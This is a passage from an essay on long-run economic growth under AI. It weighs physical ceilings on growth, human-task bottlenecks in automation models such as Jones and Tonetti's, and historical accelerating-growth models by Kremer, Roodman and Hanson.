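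Other ways of measuring the ceiling give similar rates. If GWP cannot grow faster than energy use, the relevant limit is the output of all the stars in the galaxy. In Tom Murphy's projection, which Vinding also reports, energy use grows tenfold every century and reaches this limit at 10^25 times its present level. Spread over 25,000 years, that increase averages 0.23% a year, just inside the simmer range. Nuclear fusion would not help much, because any new source would soon have to outshine the sun. Vinding calculates that even if people could effortlessly turn all the galaxy's other ordinary matter into stars, energy use could keep growing at that pace for only about another fifty years.

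Computing power also has a limit. The physicist Lawrence Krauss estimates that it can keep doubling every two years for less than 400 years, even if civilisation expands at the speed of light. That is at most 200 doublings, or about 0.55% a year if spread over 25,000 years. The energy limit and the limit of one economy per atom differ by a factor of 10^45, but the growth rates they allow differ by less than a factor of three, so Patel is right that slow growth does not depend on a precise estimate of the ceiling.

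Vinding's conclusion that growth must soon fall to near zero does not contradict Patel. Vinding is considering a civilisation that might last more than a trillion years, and 25,000 years would be a tiny part of its history.

### The 25,000-year horizon

The length of the period affects the rates much more than the number of atoms does. Patel uses 25,000 years because he puts the nearest galaxy 25,000 light years away and assumes travel at the speed of light. He doesn't name the galaxy, but it could only be a small one. In a footnote, Sandberg and Manheim say that the Milky Way's satellite galaxies are smaller than the Milky Way and that the nearest major galaxy is Andromeda. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light years away. If the economy had only the Milky Way's resources until people reached Andromeda, the highest steady rate under the ceiling would be about 0.006% a year.

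Reaching another galaxy wouldn't change much anyway. One as large as the Milky Way would double the supply of atoms and so allow one more doubling of the economy, which takes about 350 years at 0.2% growth. A small satellite galaxy would add less. So exponential growth couldn't start afresh in the 25,000th year.

People also couldn't use the whole Milky Way by then. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, and Sandberg and Manheim estimate that travellers from Earth would need at least 60,000 years to reach its far end. Leaving out the atoms beyond reach makes little difference to the maximum growth rate, because even a tenfold cut lowers it by only 0.01 percentage points. A longer period makes more difference, since the maximum rate is 0.27% over 60,000 years instead of 0.65%, and over 100,000 years it is 0.16%, below the simmer range.

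These figures all assume ships that travel at close to the speed of light. At a tenth of that speed, a journey of 25,000 light years takes 250,000 years, which lowers the maximum steady growth rate to about 0.06%. *All possible views about humanity's future are wild*, an essay on Karnofsky's blog, estimates that a ship as fast as a fast existing spacecraft would take about 1.4 billion years to reach the outer edge of the Milky Way. The essay says this is probably a massive overestimate of how long expansion would take, but the figure shows how much Patel's horizon depends on technology that nobody has.

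After the simmer, Patel expects growth to come from expansion in every direction. If settlers travel at a constant speed v and matter is spread evenly, the economy's size after t years is proportional to the volume of a sphere:

size = c·(v·t)³

growth rate = 3 / t

The speed cancels out of the second equation, so faster ships make the economy larger but do not raise its percentage growth rate at a given date. Expansion alone would produce growth of 0.3% a year after 1,000 years, 0.012% after 25,000 years and 0.0003% after a million. An economy that had been growing by 0.2% a year until the year 25,000 would slow to about a seventeenth of that rate, and its next doubling would take about 6,500 years.

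Patel knows that this kind of growth cannot keep up with exponential growth, but he still considers it pretty good. In absolute terms he has a point, since the settlers add more territory each year than the year before. But the percentage growth rate falls towards zero, which is stagnation even if the economy is still getting larger. Sandberg and Manheim also expect growth to follow t³ at best. They add that, over much longer periods, the expansion of the universe limits how much matter anyone can ever reach, so even this growth eventually ends.

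Patel suggests that the value of each atom might keep rising as civilisation spreads, because a larger economy allows more specialisation and accumulates more know-how. He admits that the speed of light severely limits trade. Someone who orders goods from 25,000 light years away waits at least 50,000 years for delivery. Exponential growth would then have to come almost entirely from rising value per atom, and it is disputed whether that value can rise without limit.

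### How much value an atom can hold

Karnofsky has another example, besides the year of perfect seconds, to show people who think value need not track matter how strange the required values would be. He imagines an experience with a market price of 10^85 dollars, about 10^71 times today's GWP. If one person had it, output would exceed one of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy. He then asks what gamble would be worth taking for it. Someone who is neutral about risk, and who values their own life at no more than a year of world output, should accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of the experience. If there were one person for every atom in the galaxy and they all took the gamble, probably none of them would win.

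Patel replies in his second post that the gamble is a bad test. Output per person is more than twice as high in the United States as in Greece, but hardly any Greeks would play Russian roulette with half the chambers loaded to emigrate. By his figures, modern Americans produce about fifty times as much per person as the Romans did. He doesn't think life is fifty times better, and he wouldn't accept a 50 in 51 chance of death to avoid being sent back to ancient Rome. Happiness does not rise in proportion to output, and people fear death for reasons beyond the happiness they would miss.

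Patel is right about the gamble, but he and Karnofsky mean different things by growth. Karnofsky explicitly assumes "really real growth", in which people each year get 2% more of whatever is valuable about today's output, so an economy fifty times larger is fifty times more valuable. Patel means market value, which can rise much faster than wellbeing. If he is right, GWP might keep rising after life has almost stopped improving. That would make long-lasting growth more plausible but less important.

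Patel also argues that people underestimate what an atom can do. He says that a single hydrogen atom can theoretically store 4 million bits of information. If value is proportional to the number of bits, this factor of 4 million raises the ceiling from 161 to about 176 and the maximum rate over 25,000 years from 0.65% to 0.71%. Growth of 2% can then last about 770 years longer. If value could instead rise in proportion to the number of different states those bits can take, which is 2 to the power of 4 million, 2% growth could last for more than 100 million years.

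Storing information isn't the same as producing something people want, and nobody has shown that an atom's value could rise with the number of its possible states. Patel doesn't claim that it could. He argues that it would be weird for nature to contain a physical constant that caps an atom's value, but concedes that unlimited value per atom would be weird too. One reader of Karnofsky's original essay on the forum LessWrong objected that value differs from the consumption of materials. Another answered that even simulated minds need computation, and that physics limits how much information fits into a region of space.

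Sandberg and Manheim argue that value must have an upper limit. People can reach only a finite amount of matter and arrange it in only a finite number of ways, so any ranking of these arrangements from worst to best has finitely many steps. The argument applies even to preferences that look infinite, such as being willing to give up any number of blueberries for one banana. The galaxy's mass would make at most 3×10^45 blueberries, so valuing a banana at slightly more than that many would lead to the same choice in every possible trade as valuing it infinitely.

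Their argument relies on current physics. In a discussion of *The Upper Limit of Value*, Manheim's forum post announcing the paper, one reader put the chance that physics is wrong about finite limits above 0.1% and argued that even so small a chance makes the expected value of the future infinite. Manheim answered that physics would have to be wrong in very specific ways. Such a small chance matters for ethical theories that multiply values by probabilities, but much less for a growth forecast, which would still be right more than 99% of the time. Vinding adds that if current physics is wrong, the true limits might also be far lower than the estimates.

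More seriously, a finite limit can be too high to matter. Sandberg and Manheim calculate that the space within reach over 100,000 years could store at most 10^134 bits. The largest number that fits in such a memory has about 3×10^133 digits, whereas 2% growth over the same period would multiply GWP by a number with only 861 digits. If value could be as large as any number the galaxy can store, the limit would not affect growth on any timescale people could care about. Sandberg and Manheim reasonably think it unlikely that value is just a matter of storing large numbers. But their case against lasting exponential growth then depends on a judgement about what people could ever want from a given amount of matter, and that judgement doesn't follow from value being finite.

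Patel's two posts also treat the limit on value per atom differently. In the first he accepts it and uses it to calculate how fast the economy could simmer, but in the second he casts doubt on it. Without the limit, there is no physical reason for growth to slow to 0.5%, and a simmer would need some other cause.

### What would keep growth at 0.2%

Patel calculates the highest steady growth rate that could last 25,000 years before reaching the limit. Even if the limit exists, he doesn't explain why an economy would grow toward it at a steady rate. Karnofsky expects the gains to come much faster. To reach such extreme levels of value, people would probably have to discover the basic principles behind what they value and how to arrange matter to get the most of it. Once they understood that, he thinks, they would soon approach the limits instead of spreading the gains over thousands of years.

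Diminishing returns to research would slow growth, but growth might then keep slowing. In the earlier example, each doubling of technology makes further progress eight times as hard. If the number of researchers stays constant and technology starts out improving by 2% a year, the rate falls to 0.5% after 50 years and 0.2% after 150, passing through the whole simmer range in a century. By the year 25,000, it is about 0.001%.

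A slowly growing population could keep the growth rate from falling. In the same example, technology eventually improves one third as fast as the number of researchers grows. If the population and the number of researchers both grow 0.15% a year, technology adds 0.05%, and output grows 0.2%. After 25,000 years there would be about 10^26 people, whose bodies would contain fewer atoms than the solar system does. This is physically possible, but anyone defending the scenario would have to explain why population growth should stay close to 0.15% for 25,000 years when it has changed so much in the last 200.

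The same mechanism fails at the upper end of the range. For output to grow 0.5% a year, the population would have to grow by almost 0.4% a year, and after 25,000 years people's bodies would need hundreds of millions of times more atoms than the galaxy has. Minds that ran on much less matter could avoid this limit. The earlier example of automated research, in which technology growth settles at 0.5% a year, doesn't help either, because it assumes the population grows 1% a year. Over 25,000 years, that would multiply the number of people by 10^108.

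With full automation, slow and steady growth would require saving and productivity to be balanced very precisely against wear. In the equation Y = A·K, the growth rate equals the saving rate times the machines' productivity, A, minus the rate of wear. Suppose people save 20% of output and 5% of the machines wear out each year. If A is 0.26, growth is 0.2% a year. A 4% increase in A doubles the growth rate, and a 4% decrease stops growth. People could adjust their saving to keep growth at 0.2%, but they would need a reason to aim for that rate.

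A civilisation might choose slow growth deliberately, perhaps to make its resources last. It would have to enforce the choice on settlers thousands of light years away. Suppose a group with 1% of the economy breaks the rule and grows by 1% a year while everyone else grows by 0.2%. If the group has room to expand, its economy will be as large as all the others combined after about 580 years, with more than 24,000 years of the simmer left.

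## The case for slow growth from tasks that stay human

Growth could also stay slow without anyone choosing it. Many economists expect weak links, the essential tasks that machines can't do, to keep AI from raising growth much in the coming decades.

The idea goes back to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. He named his "O-ring" theory after the rubber seals whose failure in cold weather caused the space shuttle Challenger to explode in 1986. In Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Timothy Taylor, managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, applies the theory to AI. On this view, growth depends less on how fast AI improves than on what else production needs.

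### Two tasks that need each other

Suppose an economy has two tasks, one for machines and one for people, with outputs M and H. A standard equation for total output is

Y = (½·M^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·H^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily more of one task makes up for less of the other. At σ = 0.5 the equation becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5/M + 0.5/H)

Let both outputs start at 1, and let only the machines improve:

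| Output of the machines' task | Total output, σ = 0.5 | Total output, σ = 1 | Total output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 32 | 266 |
| infinite | 2 | infinite | infinite |

Below an elasticity of one, total output has a ceiling that only the people can raise. At one or above, there is no ceiling.

The history of computers suggests that the elasticity is below one. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their income on it as it became cheaper. Jones and Tonetti report that a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American private-business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. This is good evidence about computers as businesses have used them so far, but weaker evidence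 about machines that could take over whole jobs, because the tasks that computers do would then change too.

### Infinite productivity in part of the economy

The same equation gives the effect of doing some tasks infinitely well. Let s be the share of GDP that now pays for those tasks. In a competitive economy, each group of tasks contributes its share of GDP to the sum inside the brackets. Below an elasticity of one, the exponent on each task's output is negative, so the contribution of a task with infinite output is zero. The sum falls to 1 − s of its old value, and output rises to

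Y_new / Y_old = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1)) = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is one, so infinitely productive software would multiply GDP by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. Jones and Tonetti also consider all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s = 1/3. At σ = 0.3, GDP is multiplied by 1.5^(0.3/0.7), a gain of about 19% (they print 18%). Taylor reports a separate calculation by Charles Jones, in which AI replaces half of all economic inputs and GDP also rises by 19%. The formula gives that result if s = 1/2 and σ = 0.2.

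The 19% gain is small partly because of an unstated assumption in the formula that people who used to do the automated work do no other work. If all the office workers instead moved into the remaining human work and did it as well as the people already there, labour in that work would double and the gain would be 48%. Once investment had restored the usual ratio of capital to output, the gain would reach about 170%, which would add about 5% a year to growth if spread over twenty years. Retraining would never go so smoothly, but 19% is still closer to a minimum than to a forecast.

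### What automation has contributed since 1950

Jones and Tonetti then measure how much growth has come from automation and use the results to simulate the future. (This is Charles Jones, who also devised the 1995 idea production function, not Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report.) Their results have changed between versions, so the figures here come from the version of 29 March 2026 unless another date is given.

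They start from total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and extra capital do not explain. In American private business it grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. They split this growth into two parts:

productivity growth = (people's improvement + other sources) + (capital's share of income) × (machines' lead)

The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people improve at theirs. The calculation gives growth of −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%, or about 1.2%, so almost all the growth comes from this lead. The 3.6-percentage-point lead is a lower bound.

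A company replaces a worker with a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves no money. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving.

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and about 81% in 2023. If they had been limited to their 1950 tasks, those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of reaching 42%. Further improvements to the machines would have hardly mattered, and at least 87% of productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened. If automation had been frozen in 1987, retail and software would have lost half of their productivity growth, and the computer industry a fifth.

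This result implies that AI adds a great deal to growth when it lets machines do more kinds of work, but little when it only makes them better at what they already do.

### Three endings

Jones and Tonetti simulate the future using the idea production function with the same exponents as the earlier example. New ideas make machines more productive, and companies automate a task once machines become the cheaper way to do it. This raises output, which pays for more research.

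The long-run outcome depends on how many tasks stay human:

| Tasks left to people in the long run | Capital's share of income | Growth of income per person |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rises to 100% | Explodes |
| 3% | Falls to zero | Falls to about 0.5% a year |
| A share that shrinks towards zero but never gets there | Settles at about 36% | Keeps rising; explodes if machines improve fast enough |

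If every task is automated, the economy ends up in the Y = A·K case with A itself growing. But if 3% of tasks always need people, income can eventually grow only as fast as people get better at those tasks.

The timing depends on how fast machines improve. In a simulation that continues the trends of American private business, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 people are just 13% richer than if growth had stayed at 2%. All three endings look the same for about 75 years, so slow growth this century would not show whether growth would explode in the next.

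In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Before that happens, growth has to pass 30%, so the paper, though famous for its slow-growth argument, also includes a scenario with explosive growth within a few decades.

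Weak links still slow this explosion. Jones and Tonetti estimate that a simple feedback equation with the same starting growth and strength would reach infinity after about 23 years, while their full simulation takes about 40. But the simulation starts in 2020 with growth at twice its actual rate. It depicts an economy that behaves like the computer industry, and the American economy as a whole has not behaved that way.

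The case in which human tasks shrink towards zero is more volatile than the slow simulation suggests. Jones and Tonetti calculate a number, Φ, for how strongly extra output leads to further output through ideas and automation. As long as Φ is below one, growth in income per person eventually settles at

growth per person = Φ·n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. Continuing past trends gives Φ = 0.95, and with 1% population growth the economy is heading for 19% a year, though it will take a very long time to get there. At Φ = 0.90 it would be heading for 9%, at 0.97 for 32%, and from one upwards growth explodes. If the population stops growing while Φ is below one, growth in income per person eventually falls to zero. Small differences in an uncertain number, or in birth rates, separate stagnation from explosion.

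All these simulations concern American income per person, not GWP, which could grow faster while poorer countries catch up.

### A reason for growth to simmer

Permanent weak links would explain why growth settles at 0.2% to 0.5% a year in Patel's simmer scenario. Jones and Tonetti chose the 0.5% by introspection. They ask how much better today's graduates are than those of 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer, and conclude that the difference is probably small, apart from the effects of better nutrition.

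The explanation works better for centuries than for Patel's 25,000 years. Over that period, improvement of 0.5% a year would make people 10^54 times better at teaching small children. It would also slow down long before then under the paper's own equations. People's skill at each task grows half as fast as the stock of ideas, which in the long run grows a third as fast as total output. If income per person grows at a rate g and the population at n, then

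g = (g + n) / 6, so g = n / 5

If the population grew 1% a year, income per person would eventually grow 0.2% a year and total output 1.2%, which is above the simmer range. No population can keep growing 1% a year for thousands of years, and with a constant population, growth would fall to zero. For total output to grow 0.2% a year, the population would have to grow by about 0.17%. Weak links can explain why growth would become slow, but a simmer that lasts millennia also requires a population that grows at a small, steady rate.

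### How far the results depend on two inputs

Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of 0.3, and they measured past automation by asking ChatGPT. Both choices matter a great deal. The table shows their estimates for other values, together with the gain from infinitely productive cognitive work at each elasticity:

| Assumption | Machines' lead, points a year (at least) | Productivity growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 (at least) | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
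|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% | 5% |
| σ = 0.3 | 3.6 | 87% | 19% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 | 134% | 50% |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast | 0.1 | no figure | 19% |

A loss of 134% means that automation explains more than all of the growth, so other influences must have reduced productivity.

The evidence for an elasticity below one is fairly strong, though it doesn't establish a specific value. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that found an average elasticity of 0.3 between capital and labour, and newer studies that estimate 0.4 to 0.7. These estimates include the effect of companies automating more tasks when wages rise, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower. In their version of 15 January 2026, Jones and Tonetti assumed an elasticity of 0.5 and put the gain from cognitive automation at 50%. According to a critic of a later version, they had lowered the assumed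 elasticity to 0.2 by July.

The measure of automation is the weaker input. ChatGPT listed 100 or more essential tasks for each industry, then judged how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. Its instructions were to include tasks that are now fully mechanised, such as painting cars, which may have made automation look faster than it was. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the machines' minimum lead would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method could attribute only a few per cent of past growth to automation. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary, but that would not correct an error ChatGPT makes every time.

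The forecasts are subject to the same uncertainty. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for Φ in which an automation rate of 1.7% a year puts Φ just below one and a rate of 1.8% puts it just above. Nobody can measure automation that precisely. Even so, the more general point holds that in an economy with weak links, growth accelerates only gradually at first.

### The dispute about future automation

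Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, calls the January version of the paper a reasonable account of past growth but doubts that it will change the minds of people who expect AI to transform the economy. Balsinde, in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarises a February presentation of that work, in which even full automation took about two centuries to produce infinite income.

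Coey's main objection is that the model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task together. Research would instead concentrate on the tasks that hold back production, because they are the most profitable to automate. This is plausible, but companies had the same incentive over the past seventy years, and the measured automation rate already includes the results. Research aimed at such tasks would speed up growth only if AI made it more successful than before.

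He also suggests adding digital workers, whose number would grow with investment in AI. The model already lets machines replace people completely at any task they can do, so calling some of them workers changes little unless digital workers could learn new tasks much faster than earlier machines did. He further suggests that people and machines might do the hardest tasks together. Better machines would then make people more productive at the tasks that limit growth, and the 0.5% could be much too low. The model also can't represent AI research that improves AI, a feedback that Davidson and three co-authors model separately. Coey admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them into a model.

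McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, went further in July 2026, predicting growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest simulation of the later version he was discussing. He argues that the elasticity between human and machine tasks stops mattering once no weak link requires human labour. Human labour would then no longer limit growth, though energy or materials still might. He expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030. The data behind the historical estimates end between 2017 and 2023, which he considers too early to reflect AI that can learn many kinds of task.

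McCluskey is right that once every task is automated, growth explodes at any elasticity, and Jones and Tonetti's model gives the same result. The disagreement is about when full automation will happen. His evidence is mostly AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks, including measurements by the organisation METR of how long a task AI can complete. He extends this trend to physical work, where he thinks the remaining problems are ordinary hardware engineering. If capable robots arrive ten or twenty years later than he expects, the weak links will remain for that much longer.

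Charles Jones (2026), in the May slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses self-driving cars as a warning about such forecasts. The technology is still spreading more than twenty years after a robot-car race in 2005. More broadly, he points out that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electric light, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. He considers it pessimistic but possible that each great invention only kept growth from slowing, and that AI will do the same. The computing power on a desk is about 100 million times that of the best computers of the early 1970s, but productivity has not risen nearly as much.

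That record is a good reason to distrust forecasts of a sudden jump. But none of those inventions could do nearly all human work, so it doesn't show how growth would respond to one that can. Charles Jones himself doesn't expect AI to be unimportant. He thinks it will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and that changes which take thirty years instead of five can still be very large. In the abstract of his paper, he writes that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. (He also thinks weak links may speed up the risks from AI.)

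### Why spending shifts to whatever stays scarce

Weak links matter in consumption as well as in production. When a product becomes cheaper, people buy more of it but usually spend less on it overall, and they spend the savings on things that haven't become cheaper. This is why manufacturing has shrunk as a share of rich economies even though its productivity has risen faster than that of services. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Live music, teaching and nursing take up a growing share of income because their productivity grows so slowly.

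The disease slows growth because the growth rate of the whole economy is an average of the growth rates of its products, weighted by spending. Take the two-task equation with σ = 0.5, and let machine-made output grow 30% a year and human services 0.5%:

| Year | Machine-made output | Human services | Share of spending on machine-made output | Growth of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 15% |
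| 5 | 3.7 | 1.03 | 22% | 7% |
| 10 | 14 | 1.05 | 7% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 190 | 1.10 | 0.6% | 0.7% |

After twenty years, people have 190 times as many machine-made goods, but the whole economy is only 2.2 times its original size. If machine-made output doubled every year instead, economic growth would start at 50% but fall to 0.6% within ten years.

Slower growth in GWP could thus happen alongside enormous physical change. The economy in the last row has factories on an unprecedented scale, yet its growth statistics look like stagnation, so slow growth would not show that technology was advancing slowly.

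Several things could delay the slowdown. New machine-made products would attract new spending, and billions of people are still far from having enough of the existing ones. Countries competing for military power might keep buying more weapons as prices fell, because each would want more than its rivals. Most importantly, GWP includes investment, so machines that build more machines could keep it growing despite the shortage of human services.

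Shorter working hours would slow growth. People have tended to work less as they grew richer, which Charles Jones considers a good thing. But in an economy that depends on human tasks, output falls in proportion to the hours people spend on them. In the scenario with permanent weak links, the economy grows by 0.5% a year, so a 0.5% annual fall in hours would cancel out all of that growth.

### Whether any task has to stay human

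Jones and Tonetti expect some tasks to stay human for decades, such as calming a dementia patient at night, rewiring an old building, teaching kindergarten, closing a difficult business deal and playing professional sport. McCluskey expects that by about 2030 machines will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires.

Forecasts about human ability matter most for the coming decades, and past forecasts of rapid replacement have a mixed record. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. Charles Jones points out that there are now more radiologists than before, and they earn more. Reading scans is only one part of the job, and when a machine speeds up one part, the rest becomes more valuable. He thinks automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise wages, while automating all of them lowers wages, as he expects for Uber drivers.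 In *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), Benjamin Jones also argues that bottlenecks could make automation good for workers. A job can therefore survive for many years after machines have learned most of it. But the radiology example shows only that partial automation leaves work for people, not that the remaining tasks are beyond machines.

Over centuries, limits on what machines can do are a poor reason to expect permanent weak links. Rewiring a house requires perception, planning and skilled hands, and people supply all three with ordinary matter. Nobody has identified a physical law that prevents a machine from doing the same. These limits could produce the 0.5% ending on their own only if some essential task remained beyond every future machine, however long research continued.

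Preference is a better reason for tasks to stay human. Charles Jones suggests that people may choose to value experiences that involve other people, such as art, music and sport. People could still want to watch human races even if robots ran faster. Some parents might want a human teacher even if a machine taught better, and some believers might want a human priest. Better technology cannot remove these weak links, because part of what the buyer wants is for a human to do the work.

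Such preferences could keep a large part of spending on human work indefinitely, but tastes can change, especially among people who grow up with capable machines. If people came to accept a machine's company as a fairly good substitute for a person's, the elasticity of substitution would rise above one and spending would move back to machines.

Even fixed preferences for human work would not hold back the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti use the same production function for consumption, investment and research, so a task that always needs people slows down all three. That makes sense for wiring, which chip factories need as much as houses do, but less sense for concerts and kindergartens, since machines can design better chips and build more robots without either. If people are essential only to some of what consumers enjoy, consumption may grow slowly while the machine economy keeps accelerating.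 Preferences could stop that acceleration only if they also applied to production, for example if owners or voters insisted on human approval of every new factory and every line of research.

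## What past growth supports

Nobody has yet observed an economy in which machines do most of the work, so people on both sides also appeal to history. Over the past 10,000 years or so, growth in gross world product (GWP) has risen from a few thousandths of a per cent a year to about 3%. Over the past 150 years, income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year without speeding up. People who extrapolate from the longer record expect explosive growth within decades, while those who use the shorter one expect growth to change little. Their forecasts mostly concern the years to 2100.

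According to Davidson, growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the pattern continued, growth would reach 30% a year within a few decades. To forecast the near future, Davidson relies more on the recent record, because its data are better, and for later dates more on the long record.

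### More people, more ideas

The economist behind the O-ring theory also proposed an explanation for the long acceleration. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that an idea costs the same to invent however many people use it. A larger population has more potential inventors, and everyone can use what they find. For most of history, better technology led to larger populations and not to richer families. In his simplest model,

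growth of technology = g·P

growth of population = (growth of technology) / (1−α)

where P is the population, g is each person's research productivity and 1−α is land's share of output. If land's share is one third, technology that is 1% better supports 3% more people. Together the equations make the growth rate of population proportional to its size, so twice as many people grow twice as fast.

Kremer's figures roughly fit this pattern. The world's population was about 4 million in 10,000 BCE and growing by 0.0045% a year. By the 1960s it was about 3 billion and growing by 2% a year, so it was about 750 times as large and its growth rate was about 450 times as high. Kremer also reports that, among societies with no contact with one another, those with larger initial populations had faster technological change. This evidence doesn't depend on fitting a curve to a single history.

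Some populous countries have invented little and stayed poor. Kremer responds to this objection by arguing that ideas cross borders, so the relevant population is everyone in contact with one another. Belgium is rich because its people can use technology that was mostly invented elsewhere.

Growth of this kind reaches infinity at a finite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. But according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020.

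### Infinite output in 2047

David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied the same idea to GWP. The technical version of his work, Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses an equation with a random part:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + random shocks

Here Y is GWP, s measures how effectively the economy turns output into further growth, and δ, which is slightly negative, stands for wear and loss. Leaving out the shocks and dividing by Y gives

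growth rate = s·Y^B + δ

If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Roodman estimates B at 0.55 from data that begin in 10,000 BCE, so each doubling of GWP raises the growth rate by nearly half. The shocks represent events such as plagues and lucky inventions. Depending on these shocks, the same equation can produce an economic takeoff thousands of years earlier or later than the actual one.

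Starting from gross world product in 2019, Roodman's model gives a probability of about 1 in 10^69 that output never becomes infinite, though he had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. The median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years. According to Davidson's forum post *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model gives a 50% chance of growth reaching 30% a year by 2043.

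Roodman's published estimates also make it possible to compare the equation with what happened:

| Period | Growth rate from the equation at the start of the period | Actual average growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.32% | 0.31% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

The curve follows the broad rise but misses the two most recent changes in growth. Growth in the industrial era was much faster than the curve predicts. When Roodman fits the model only to data before 1820, actual output in 1820 lies at the 95th percentile of his simulations. In recent decades, growth has been slower than the curve predicts. At the 2019 level of output, the equation gives growth of about 7% a year, but the economy grew by 2.9%.

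The date at which the fitted curve reaches infinity has also moved later. Roodman's median estimate is 2031 using data through 2000, and 2047 using data through 2019. Anyone who had treated the curve as a forecast in 2000 would have expected growth to accelerate dramatically by now.

Roodman thinks an infinity in a growth model means that the model omits something that starts to matter as growth speeds up. In one simulation he adds natural resources that a growing economy uses up, and growth accelerates until output collapses. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and his results support that conclusion much better than they support any particular date.

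### How much of the record is guesswork

Critics of such curves point out that the early figures are partly guesses. Roodman and Kremer both take most of their ancient population numbers from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Published estimates of past world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but researchers often copied or adjusted one another's numbers, so this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

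Early incomes are even less certain. Roodman assumes that everyone in 10,000 BCE lived on $400 a year, an estimate of bare subsistence, and fills gaps before 1500 by letting income rise and fall with population. His early GWP series is therefore little more than population multiplied by a nearly constant number, so fitting a model to it adds little to Kremer's evidence. The method also shows average income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death.

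Roodman uses error ranges of ±100% for 10,000 BCE, ±75% for the year 1, ±25% for 1700 and ±1% for 2000. If all the figures are too high or too low by roughly these amounts, the median date moves only to 2050 or 2043. Using yearly observations after 1950 moves it further, to 2073. Roodman prefers one observation per decade for that period, so that short-term ups and downs don't distort the estimate.

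Poor data are a bigger problem for working out how growth accelerated. In Roodman's series, gross world product rises by 53% between the years 1 and 1000, which is less than the possible error in the starting figure. Nobody can tell from such numbers whether the economy grew slowly in that millennium or hardly grew at all, or whether growth over the whole record sped up smoothly or in steps.

### Separate eras

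Robin Hanson argued for steps in 2000. He modelled world output as a sum of exponential terms:

Y = a·e^(g₁t) + b·e^(g₂t) + c·e^(g₃t)

When economic output is modeled as a sum of exponential terms, the fastest-growing term can start out too small to notice but eventually determines the growth rate of the whole economy. Hanson identified three such eras, hunting, farming and industry, each growing around a hundred times faster than the one before. If another era followed the same pattern, the economy would double in days or weeks.

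Hanson's reading fits steady modern growth better than Roodman's curve does, because it implies steady growth within each era. Roodman's own tests also suggest that nineteenth-century growth departed from the earlier pattern. But three eras contain only two transitions, too few to establish how large the next jump would be or when it would come. The equation also doesn't explain what starts a new era, so someone who expects AI to start one needs a separate argument, such as one based on the growth models of transformative AI.

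The two readings differ less over the very long run. Roodman notes that if eras kept arriving faster and faster, Hanson's sequence would also end in a singularity. The difference matters a good deal for the coming decades, because Hanson's reading allows growth to stay near 3% until shortly before an explosion.

### How richer families broke the loop

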